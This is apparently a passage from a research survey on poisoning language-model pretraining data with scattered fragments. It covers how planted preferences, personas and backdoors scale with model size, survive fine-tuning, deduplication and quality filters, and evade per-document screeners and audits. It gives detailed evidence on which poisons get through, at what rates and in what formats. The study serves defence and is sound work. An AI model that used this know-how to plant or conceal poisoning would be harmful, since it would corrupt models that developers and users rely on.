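Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line relating a trait's rate on the training topic (*p*_in) to its rate off the topic (*p*_out), Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_in), and found roughly the same line for models of different sizes. So if you know how often a model shows the trait on the training topic, also knowing the model's size does little to help you predict how often it will show the trait elsewhere.

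Size can still matter indirectly if a larger model learns the trait better from the same data. Suppose that α is −0.5 and β is 0.8 for some pair of topics. A small model that gives unsafe advice on the training topic 50% of the time would do so on the other topic 31% of the time. With the same α and β, a larger model that reached 84% on the training topic would reach 62% on the other.

The five models had between 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and only two came from the same series, so this is a narrow test of size. There were also exceptions, such as unsafe advice spreading from extreme sports to medicine, where the slope was 0.16 for Olmo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

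In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) covered a much wider range, fine-tuning GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They gave the models unfinished sentences on unrelated topics, such as what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model score the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code.

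Larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap in scores. The only two open models that became misaligned in both training runs were the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. The correlation rose to 0.90 for models trained on reckless medical advice, but that advice is closer to the subjects of the test, so part of the effect may be direct learning. Earlier work on models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters had found a weak trend in the opposite direction, which could have been due to chance.

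These results don't necessarily contradict the shared line, because Schreiber and Goldstein did not compare models that had learned the trait equally well. But they make it risky to extend the line to very large models. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code after 8 training steps but showed no measurable misalignment elsewhere. It became badly misaligned during the remaining steps. Either the last bit of learning on the training topic matters a lot, or something other than the rate on that topic determines how far the trait spreads.

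### What survives post-training

Graf and colleagues tested whether a brand preference planted in pretraining would survive fine-tuning. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as comfort, safety or cost. They put 40 of these into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. Each answer stated the preference outright, for example that pilots prefer Boeing planes, so the models did not have to infer it from scattered evidence.

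They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data. The test compared the probability of an answer favouring the attacker's company with that of the same answer with the names swapped. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model preferred the attacker's company, compared with a clean model of the same size:

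| Model size | 0.001%: before | after | 0.01%: before | after | 0.1%: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Like the gibberish backdoor, the preference seems to depend mainly on the number of poisoned tokens. Larger models seem more vulnerable at the lowest poison share before fine-tuning, but they also trained on more text, so the same share gave the largest model 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. Sorting all 15 results by the number of poisoned tokens mostly removes the effect of size. For example, the 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points with 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the 709-million-parameter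 model by 11.1 with 284,000. Across all the results, the shift rises fairly steadily from 3.0 points at 26,000 tokens to 18.6 at 2.6 million, then levels off.

Fine-tuning removed more of the preference from larger models. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. The number of poisoned tokens can't explain this, because in the example above the smaller model kept 5.5 points and the larger one kept 1.5. The pattern is less clear in absolute terms. At the lowest share, the largest model kept a slightly larger shift than the smallest, though differences of a point or two mean little with only 20 test questions per pair of companies.

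The format of the poison also mattered. The figures in the table are for poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, which made the text more like an ordinary comment, the preference before fine-tuning was about as strong as with the labels. After fine-tuning, the shift at the highest share was 9.0 points in the smallest model and disappeared in the largest.

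Fine-tuning used the same learning rate for every model. Larger models often need lower rates, so the shared rate may have changed them more than a developer's own settings would. The poison was also very repetitive. If each text was about 50 tokens long, the largest model was trained on each of the 40 texts roughly 26,000 times when the share of poison was highest. Fragments written by an attacker would be much more varied, which might make what a model learns from them harder to remove.

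*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) introduced this kind of test and found that the planted preferences consistently survived post-training. Its models had up to 7 billion parameters, but Souly and colleagues note that the large ones were trained on less text than usual for their size, so it is hard to tell whether they would have followed Graf and colleagues' trend with the usual amount of text.

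Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for a backdoor. After all post-training, the ordinary-looking cue worked at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% in the 4-billion model. For the rarer cue, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison, so neither the amount of poison nor its share can explain the increase.

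However, the larger models may have learned the rule better in the first place, rather than kept more of what they learned. The backdoor barely showed before fine-tuning, so the researchers had no earlier rate to compare with the final one. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the later stages of post-training hardly changed the rate once fine-tuning had made the backdoor appear.

Another likely reason for the different trends is that clean conversations rarely contain the cue, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor, but they contain many balanced answers, which could weaken a preference between two companies. A persona or allegiance meant for ordinary conversations is more like the brand preference, while a persona with a trigger is more like the backdoor. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training removed backdoors less effectively from larger models, though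 the researchers had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

### The case for a trend

These experiments don't establish how model size affects inference from fragments. The two that compared sizes within a model family gave conflicting results, and their largest models had only 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Effects of size can also appear suddenly. If Schreiber and Goldstein had stopped at 120 billion parameters, they would have found no open model that became misaligned in both runs. A flat or falling trend among small models therefore offers little reassurance about the largest ones.

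Comparing models from different generations doesn't solve the problem, because newer models also differ in their data, architecture and post-training, and sometimes in how researchers can fine-tune them. The LoRA experiments on Gemma 3 showed that a change of method alone can turn failure into success, so a gap between GPT-3.5 and a current model could have many causes.

Larger models probably need fewer fragments when the fragments are rare, as Huang and colleagues showed for a hidden order. But larger models usually train on more text, which dilutes the fragments. For the stated facts that Gu and colleagues studied, these two effects would nearly cancel. It is much less certain whether a larger model would keep an inferred preference through post-training, because nobody has measured this in models of any size.

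Researchers could test this by repeating the proposed station-timetable experiment with models of several sizes from the same family. In one set of runs, they would train every model on the same corpus to isolate the effect of model size. In a second set, they would train larger models on larger corpora, which is closer to what an attacker faces when developers build a larger model.

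## What deduplication and quality filters remove

Most of the fragments an attacker puts on the web will never reach a model, because developers discard most of what they collect. Olmo 3's developers reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion before choosing what to train on. Discarding this much makes an attack harder, but these steps remove bad writing, foreign languages and repetition, all of which an attacker can avoid.

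### From web page to training text

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved snapshots of the web since 2007. It stores each page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, so it misses anything those scripts would load. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no advertising text.

An extraction program then picks out the main text and drops menus, footers and similar clutter. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), models trained on the output of either of two common extractors scored at least 2.5 points higher than models trained on Common Crawl's plain text.

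Ettinger and colleagues then applied simple rules to drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or stock spam phrases. They also kept only pages that a small classifier labelled as English. Together these steps removed 84.6% of the documents. C4, an older corpus, uses a crude rule that keeps only lines ending in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found that this rule alone discards around 30% of the text.

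After removing duplicates, Ettinger and colleagues applied a quality classifier, which scores how closely a page resembles a set of good examples. The good examples were mainly chatbot conversations and answers to questions, and the bad examples were ordinary web pages. The team divided the pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality levels, then favoured the higher levels when choosing training data.

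Other developers use a different order. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes removing duplicates before filtering, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes first splitting web pages by subject and using no quality classifier on the mathematical ones. An outsider therefore can't be sure which checks a fragment will go through.

### Errors that pass the filters

None of these steps checks whether a page is true. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the output of Poison Fountain, a public service that generates deliberately faulty text and code for AI crawlers to collect. They checked 322 samples by hand and found errors in 68%. Yet Poison Fountain's code passed a published filtering pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary GitHub code, so filtering barely changed the proportion of faulty code.

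C4's filters kept 50.8% of the faulty text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DataComp-LM's kept 0.1%. Most of the losses came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. That rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often, so the lower figures don't mean that the filters detected errors. On its own, DataComp-LM's quality classifier would have kept 42.6% of the faulty text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

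Zhang and colleagues also looked for the output of a trap that feeds crawlers endless pages of generated nonsense. They found 36 such pages in two Common Crawl snapshots, one of which was also in FineWeb. They recommend that developers check facts and test code. These checks could catch much of Poison Fountain's output, but would not catch fragments like the Station 14 timetables, which contain no errors.

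### Copies, near-copies and paraphrases

Exact deduplication computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a document's text, and keeps one document for each fingerprint. In *CuraWeb* (2026), this step cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. But changing a single comma changes the fingerprint, so developers also look for near-duplicates by comparing the word sequences in two documents. Consider these sentences:

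- The morning train from Crewe reaches Station 14 in 35 minutes.
- The evening train from Crewe reaches Station 14 in 35 minutes.
- Passengers leaving Hereford at noon arrive at Station 14 before one.

Each sentence contains nine three-word sequences. The first two sentences share seven of these and contain 11 distinct sequences between them, so their Jaccard similarity (shared sequences divided by total distinct sequences) is 7/11, or about 64%. The first and third sentences share none, so their similarity is zero, but together they reveal much more about where Station 14 is than the first two do.

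Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so developers usually estimate the similarity with a method called MinHash. It applies a hash function to every word sequence in a document and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result is equal to their Jaccard similarity, *s*. Penedo and colleagues used five-word sequences and 112 hash functions, in 14 groups of eight. They counted two documents as duplicates if all eight results matched in at least one group, which happens with probability

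1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

One deduplication setup catches 77% of document pairs that are 75% similar, 5% of those that are 50% similar, and less than 0.1% of those that are 30% similar. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a setup with a sharper cut-off, which uses 9,000 hash functions. It also catches about three quarters of pairs at 75% similarity, but 99.4% at 80%.

Semantic deduplication can also catch paraphrases. In the version that *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes, a model turns each document into a vector, and an algorithm clusters similar vectors. Within each cluster, the developer removes documents whose vectors have a cosine similarity above some threshold. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) combined this with MinHash and removed about 80% of a collection of web pages on manufacturing.

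Semantic deduplication might well put the Crewe and Hereford sentences in the same cluster, since both are about trains. But the cluster would also contain thousands of genuine timetables, and a threshold loose enough to treat these two sentences as duplicates would delete most of those timetables too. The two sentences differ in wording and meaning. They are related only because both fit Shrewsbury, and none of these methods measures that connection.

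Deduplication can miss texts with the same content if their wording differs enough. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for items equivalent to the programming problems in two standard tests. They then tried methods that developers use to keep test questions out of training data. MinHash combined with a search for shared 13-word sequences removed 0.09% of the equivalents for one test and none for the other. All the methods together removed 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively. These methods compared the training data with the original questions, but a developer looking for fragments of an unknown message would have no such reference.

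A deduplication pipeline can also keep exact copies by design. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, they lost up to 90% of the oldest ones, and in one old snapshot the text they kept was worse than the text they removed, so they deduplicated each snapshot separately. A fragment on a page that stays online can then enter the corpus once for every snapshot that includes the page.

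### What models learn from near-copies

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies contribute to memorisation. They added 100-token passages and altered copies of them to the training data of four small models, then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19.

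Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. In one of the models, paraphrases counted for between 0.13 and 0.34, less than copies garbled by replacing 15% of their tokens with random ones. Near-copies are also common in real training data. In a corpus that had already been deduplicated, passages that still appeared word for word about 1,000 times also had an estimated 4,000 close variants.

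Memorising a text is different from using what it implies, so these results may not show that repeating a poison makes it more effective. In the Pangolin experiment, GPT-3 learned to act on a description when trained on paraphrases of it, but hardly at all when trained on identical copies. If the same holds for latent facts, deduplication removes the kind of repetition that helps an attacker least.

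Spiesberger and colleagues found that models learn from reworded content. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were equivalent to test questions. When they fine-tuned models on reworded questions at that rate, scores on other questions from the same test rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Training on texts that were only similar to the questions barely changed the scores, so a fragment that is merely on the right subject may have no effect.

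### An estimate for web comments

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in a web comment would reach a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. Working only with the saved pages, they replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The extraction program kept 71.9% of these replacements.

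The pages then went through the filters used for Olmo 3. The rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% overall. The estimate for the whole process is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Most of the loss at the first stage comes from pages without comments. A comment that is already on a page has about a 4% chance of surviving the later stages.

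Deduplication made no difference, probably because it compares whole pages and a comment is only a small part of one. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and the researchers did not consider the gap from 5.5% significant. Whether a comment survives therefore seems to depend mostly on the page around it.

The estimate could be too high, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment systems had a form that anyone could use without an account, and a simulation on saved pages can't show how many comments a website would block or delete. It could also be too low, because an attacker might choose pages that do better than average. The estimate covers only one pipeline, and the AI companies' own crawlers and filters may work differently. The results for Poison Fountain's text show how much these differences can matter.

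Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Cruder poisons mostly disappeared, with random characters surviving in 1.2% of documents and instructions repeated word for word in 1.0%. Another poison paired a nonsense trigger with unsafe answers. The answers survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, so most documents would lack the cue that the backdoor needs.

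Nobody seems to have tested whether fragments of a latent fact survive rewriting. A faithful paraphrase of a timetable has to keep the journey time, so such evidence should survive. Evidence in a writer's tone or word choice, such as the archaic bird names, is more likely to disappear.

### When removing most of the poison is not enough

Suppose an attacker publishes 10,000 reports of flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, each worded differently enough to escape deduplication. If quality filters remove 90% of them, 1,000 remain. An ideal reader needs about 120 to tell this coin from one that lands heads 70% of the time. A real model may need many more, but the inference doesn't depend on any particular report.

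The filters would distort the evidence more if they removed reports of heads more often than reports of tails. To make the 80% coin look like a 70% coin, they would have to keep reports of heads only 58% as often as reports of tails. Rules about length, language and writing quality would not normally produce such a difference.

If filtering removes the same fraction of poisoned and ordinary text, the poison's share of the corpus stays the same. Filtering then helps the developer only to the extent that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

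Removal works much better when a message can be recovered only from particular documents, as in a secret-sharing scheme that requires every share. If there are ten such documents and each has a one-in-ten chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive is one in ten billion. With 20 reworded versions of each, the chance that at least one version of all ten survives rises to about 27%, but the attacker then has to hide 200 documents, in groups of 20 that say the same thing.

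An allegiance may be vulnerable to filtering because few harmless documents could suggest that a reviewer works for Alder and doesn't just like its bicycles. If the filters happened to remove those few, the model would have evidence only that the reviewer likes the bicycles.

### Using a text's origin and history

Developers could also consider where a text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from pages or filtering them separately from the main text. Stripping is already practical, since *RefinedGAW* (2026) extracted a corpus of German academic web pages with comments switched off. However, it also removes genuine discussion and does nothing about pages that the attacker owns.

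They also suggest a provenance rule that gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Zhang and colleagues propose using public disclosures, because people who run poisoning tools often discuss them online. They found three poisoning sites in Common Crawl by following links on Reddit. But the archive also held pages from two sites that no Reddit post in their data had disclosed, both run by the developer of another tool. Someone secretly planting an allegiance would have even less reason to disclose it.

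Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing versions of a page over time and flagging pages that gained comments between crawls. Deduplication can remove the earlier versions needed for this comparison. Adding a 37-word comment to a 500-word page leaves the two versions about 93% similar, so MinHash would almost certainly treat them as duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent document in each group of duplicates, which here would be the one with the new comment. *CulturaX* (2023) goes further and removes documents that share a web address, because near-duplicate matching can miss edited versions of an article.

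A developer can avoid this loss by recording a page's history before removing copies. *RefinedGAW* keeps the dates on which crawlers saw each text, along with links to different versions from the same address. But honest pages gain new comments all the time, so a change can only mark a page as riskier. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much poison any of these remedies would remove.

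## What screening documents one at a time catches

Quality filters and deduplication don't check what a document might teach a model. A developer worried about poisoning can add a screener that does, but many screeners assess each document separately. Such a screener may have little evidence to work with, since one fragment reveals about as much about the hidden fact as one flip reveals about whether a coin is biased. Experiments on fine-tuning data suggest that the screener's success depends heavily on whether the developer already knows what the attacker is trying to plant.

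### Two kinds of error

A screener's true positive rate is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean documents it flags. Most screeners score each document and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more poisoned documents but also more clean ones.

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 1,000 poisoned ones. A screener that flags 99% of poisoned documents and 1% of clean ones would flag 990 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 10,000 would be poisoned. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work.

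Deleting every flagged document could do more harm than losing a random 1% of the corpus, because false positives tend to cluster around certain subjects. A random loss would matter little, since developers already discard most of what they collect, but a screener for hidden promotion of Alder, the invented bicycle maker, might delete much of the honest writing about bicycles. Screening for hundreds of possible targets would multiply the loss.

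Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents without any false positives. An attacker would have to supply 250,000 documents to get 250 past it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that these would still make up only about 0.0003% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. But an outsider is limited mainly by how many documents they can place, not by their share of the corpus. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, the attacker would have to try about 190 million pages instead of 190,000. A filter that accurate would be an excellent defence against someone posting comments, but it's unclear whether anyone could build one.

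### Words, vectors and judges

A word-frequency test compares the suspect dataset with a trusted reference. For each word *w*, it computes

ratio(*w*) = *f*ₛ(*w*) / *f*ᵣ(*w*)

where *f*ₛ and *f*ᵣ are the word's share of all the words in the suspect and reference datasets. (A small constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero.) The test then flags every document containing a word whose ratio is above the threshold. This works well against odd trigger words. It might also catch a name like Station 14 in a small dataset, though on the web new names appear all the time.

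Anomaly detectors often work on embeddings, the kind of vectors that semantic deduplication compares. Some flag vectors far from most others, and some look for a small separate cluster. They can succeed only if the poison differs from the surrounding text in a way that the vectors capture, and a Station 14 timetable probably wouldn't.

A developer can also have a language model judge each document. The model can recognise hints that counting words would miss, such as a reviewer's silence about a fault. But it needs instructions, and a developer who doesn't know the attacker's aim can give only vague ones.

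### Poisons that screeners caught

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of screener on fine-tuning data. They ran both the word test and the model judge in two versions, uninformed and informed. The uninformed word test used an ordinary instruction dataset as its reference, with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of another clean dataset. The uninformed judge read up to 1,000 examples, summarised any suspicious themes, then checked every example against that summary. The informed word test compared the poisoned dataset with a clean version of itself, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack and its target.

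The table shows how often each screener flagged poisoned and clean examples. The last two rows are for the researchers' own poison, which gave the model a liking for one of four targets.

| Poison | Screener | Word test: poisoned | Word test: clean | Judge: poisoned | Judge: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd trigger word | uninformed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Fragments of a persona | informed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
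| Conditional behaviour | informed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Planted liking | uninformed | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Planted liking | informed | 4.3–5.4% | – | 1.4–5.8% | – |

The persona dataset, from Betley and colleagues, is the closest of these to a distributed poison because it gives details of Adolf Hitler's life that would not alarm a reader individually. A judge that knew the target still removed every poisoned example and almost no clean ones, presumably because a language model told to look for Hitler can recognise details such as the name of his dog. This is good evidence that a screener can catch fragments with a recognisable meaning even when it looks at them one at a time.

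The word test's perfect score on the same dataset is less impressive, because the test may have detected answer tags rather than the biography. The persona appeared only with a particular answer format, and the researchers used markers such as these tags to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Fragments scattered around the web would not have them.

In the conditional dataset, which concerned Israeli dishes, the model's behaviour depended on the date. The judge again removed every poisoned example, while the word test removed none, possibly because the test considers each word separately and a condition is a combination of words. A judge can read the date and the dish together, so it can check for a condition that someone has described to it.

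The informed judge also did well against attacks designed to defeat this kind of screening. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that defences which examine one sample at a time are fundamentally limited, because an attack can consist entirely of samples that are benign on their own. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of that paper's attacks with harmless trivia questions and gave a judge the full description of each. For each attack, the judge removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and none of the 1,035 clean ones. The limit therefore applies mainly to a defender who doesn't know the scheme.

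Draganov and colleagues report results only for informed screeners on the persona and the conditional behaviour. For a developer, it matters more whether an uninformed judge would notice anything odd about the name of a dog. These tests also don't show how often a judge would flag honest documents on the same subject. A judge told that Station 14 is secretly Shrewsbury could find the timetables easily, but one told that someone is promoting Alder would have to separate the planted reviews from those of genuine fans.

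### A poison that got through

The researchers' own poison consisted of ordinary-looking short answers that made a model favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. No version of the word test or the judge flagged more than 6% of it, and the uninformed screeners flagged clean data at similar or higher rates. The word test mostly reacted to irrelevant features such as code formatting. The informed judge removed some answers faintly connected to the target, including a list of party supplies that mentioned "bin liners", a British term.

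Draganov and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on what remained and asked each one 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite religion". Models trained on clean data named the target 0.25% of the time on average. The average was 56% after random removal of 10% of the poisoned data, between 52% and 53% after either version of the word test or the uninformed judge, and 48% after the informed judge. Rewriting every answer with another model worked best, but the average was still 36%.

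The results behind these averages vary widely. With rewriting instead of random removal, GPT-4.1 Mini's rate fell from 78% to 24% for Reagan but rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between defences mean little.

Four detectors based on embeddings also failed on GPT-4.1 Mini, leaving rates between 30% and 82%. The test was hard for methods that look for a poisoned minority, because the datasets contained only poisoned examples. The researchers also trained a classifier on examples of the poison, an advantage that no real defender would have. It sorted examples into five classes (clean or one of the four targets) and was at most 40% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the liking for Stalin, which it recognised best, but left rates of 34% to 56% for the other three targets.

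It isn't clear how the answers carry the liking. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording with particular subjects. If so, each answer contains a little evidence, though far less than a biographical detail would. The data worked on several model families, unlike the number sequences that passed on a love of cats in subliminal learning. But nobody has shown that a reader could deduce the target from these answers, so the poison's survival is weak evidence about whether fragments with a readable message would also survive. The planted trait is also only a liking, and there is no sign that the models would serve the target's interests.

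### Share, model size and audits

For this poison, the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers planted the liking for Catholicism in Gemma 3, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. The gibberish backdoor behaved differently, perhaps because clean text counteracts a liking but not the response to a rare trigger.

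If an attack's success depends on the poison's share of the dataset, a screener that removes a few percent of the poison barely weakens the attack. In a dataset that is 40% poison, removing 6% of the poisoned examples lowers the share only to 38.5%. Adding clean data would help more, but the developer would need a large supply known to be clean. These shares are far higher than an outsider could reach in pretraining.

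To test the effect of model size, Draganov and colleagues made datasets that each favoured one of 30 public figures, and trained Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on each dataset. On average, the models named the favoured figure 7, 9 and 14 percentage points more often after training. The increase was at least 10 points for six of the 30 people in each of the two smaller models and for eleven in the largest. For Neil Armstrong, it was 0, 20 and 54 points.

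Figures that a model already preferred tended to be easier to plant, especially in the smaller models, but there were clear exceptions. All three models preferred Richard Feynman to most of the other figures, yet training hardly made them name him more often. A model's existing preferences are therefore a poor guide to which targets a developer should worry about.

The researchers also audited the models that favoured Reagan. They asked each model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and used GPT-5 to check for suspicious answers. GPT-5 flagged every evaluation of the four poisoned models and 30% of those of an unpoisoned Gemma 3. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of cases for GPT-4.1, 30% for the poisoned Gemma 3 and none for the other two. The only control was a Gemma model, so some of the gap for the non-Gemma models may come from differences between models. Petri,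 an automated tool in which one model questions another, gave the poisoned models scores close to the control's.

Direct questions were much less effective against a version of the poison that made models favour Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan. GPT-5 found something wrong in 80% of evaluations for Gemma 3, but in 20% or fewer for the other three models, compared with 10% for the control. GPT-5 never identified the backdoor. This version also survived the informed judge and rewriting.

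### Anomaly detectors on crowdsourced data

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) gave anomaly detectors a fairer test. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean mathematics examples, as a malicious contributor to a shared dataset might. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model leak other contributors' data, not to give it a persona. The researchers ran three detectors on the questions, on the answers and on both together, with a threshold meant to flag the most unusual 2%.

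Five of the nine combinations found no poison at all. The best one, which learns what normal answers look like, found 39% of it, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. That is far better than flagging 2% of the examples at random. A language model that judged each example's quality and safety flagged nearly 5% of all the examples but found only 4% of the poison, so it did no better than chance.

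### When the defender doesn't know the target

An uninformed judge has to use a sample of the data to work out what to look for. If 2% of a dataset is poison, 1,000 random examples contain about 20 poisoned ones, which might be enough to reveal a theme. At 0.1%, they contain one on average, and a single detail from someone's life doesn't suggest a persona. Larger samples would help, but an outsider can poison such a small share of pretraining data that the sample would have to be enormous.

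A developer could instead list possible targets and run an informed judge for each. Banerjee and Aarne think that searching for a known behaviour is easier than general filtering, because there may be relatively few catastrophic behaviours. A list of governments and large companies would cover many plausible beneficiaries of a secret loyalty, but the developer would still have to think of the right target. False positives would also add up. If each search wrongly removed 0.07% of clean documents, as with the Hitler dataset, and the errors were independent, 100 searches would remove about 7% and 1,000 would remove half. In practice the errors would overlap, which would reduce the loss, but judges might also make more errors on messy web pages.

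Screening for openly harmful content can't replace knowing the target, because data that passes a safety screen can still misalign a model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed this with a small research model in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

Screening can fail even without an attacker. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report that removing fine-tuning examples with an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from a Gemini model. For two of the traits they studied, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, having a different model answer certain small sets of prompts removed the trait, but dropping those prompts altogether did not. They still don't know which examples or features of the data were responsible. So a developer may know exactly which behaviour to remove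 and still not recognise the examples that cause it.

Averaging scores like those Aden-Ali and colleagues used to select training data over a whole dataset may also reveal a suspected message. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on fine-tuning datasets that carried a hidden stereotype. They wrote a sentence stating the suspected stereotype and measured how much, on average, it raised a model's log-probability of the responses in the dataset. They did the same for 20 neutral sentences of similar form, such as one about volcanoes being powerful and unpredictable. They flagged the dataset if the average for the stereotype sentence was more than three standard deviations above the mean for the neutral sentences.

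This method flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with a religious stereotype but only one of six with a gender stereotype. The scoring model also had to be the one that wrote the data, because models from other families produced false alarms on neutral datasets. A developer collecting text from the web usually can't meet this condition.

The method also requires the developer to name the stereotype before testing for it. At this threshold, up to 0.5% of wrong guesses would raise a false alarm, which might be manageable for a single suspect dataset. In a web corpus, the fragments would also be too few to change the average noticeably.

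## Testing a whole corpus and tracing behaviour to documents

A developer could combine the evidence from many documents instead of judging each one separately. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues for something similar with captioned images, because a poison works through the combined effect of its samples, yet existing filters judge each image and caption separately. Before training, the developer can test the corpus, but has to guess which documents belong together. After training, the developer can trace a suspicious behaviour back to the documents that caused it, but only if someone has noticed the behaviour.

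### How noise hides a few hundred documents

Suppose that a program scores every document by how favourable it is to the bicycle maker Alder. Scores of clean documents vary, and their standard deviation measures how much. If the scores are independent, the sum of *N* scores has a standard deviation √*N* times as large as that of a single score. If *m* poisoned documents each score *d* standard deviations higher than a clean document would, they raise the sum by *m* × *d*. Measured in its own standard deviations, the sum therefore moves by

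*m* *d* / √*N*

If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor, √*N* is about 31,600. Each poisoned document would then have to score about 126 standard deviations above normal to move the sum by one of its own standard deviations, and a document that extreme would not look harmless. But if the auditor adds up the scores of only the 10,000 documents that mention Alder, √*N* is 100 and a *d* of 0.4 is enough.

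A shift of one standard deviation is weak evidence, since chance alone produces a rise that large about 16% of the time. To keep false alarms at 5% and missed attacks at 10%, the auditor needs a shift of about 2.9 standard deviations, which means a *d* of about 1.2. If the auditor doesn't know which name to check and tests a million of them, each with a false alarm rate of one in a million, the required shift rises to about 6.0 and *d* to 2.4. As with the coins, it is harder to make sure the right name is on the list.

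Suppose each of the 10,000 documents compares an Alder with an equally good bicycle. Honest reviewers pick the Alder half the time, while the attacker's 250 reviews always do. This raises Alder's expected wins from 5,000 to 5,125, an increase of 2.5 standard deviations. That would interest an auditor who already suspected Alder, but an auditor checking a million companies would see about 6,200 results at least as extreme by chance.

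This calculation also assumes that the auditor knows how often honest reviewers prefer an Alder. If Alder's bicycles are slightly better than their rivals, honest reviewers might pick them 51.25% of the time and produce the same total. More reviews would reduce random noise but not this uncertainty. An older collection of reviews could serve as a reference, but Alder may have improved its bicycles since then.

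### Detecting a few weak signals among many tests

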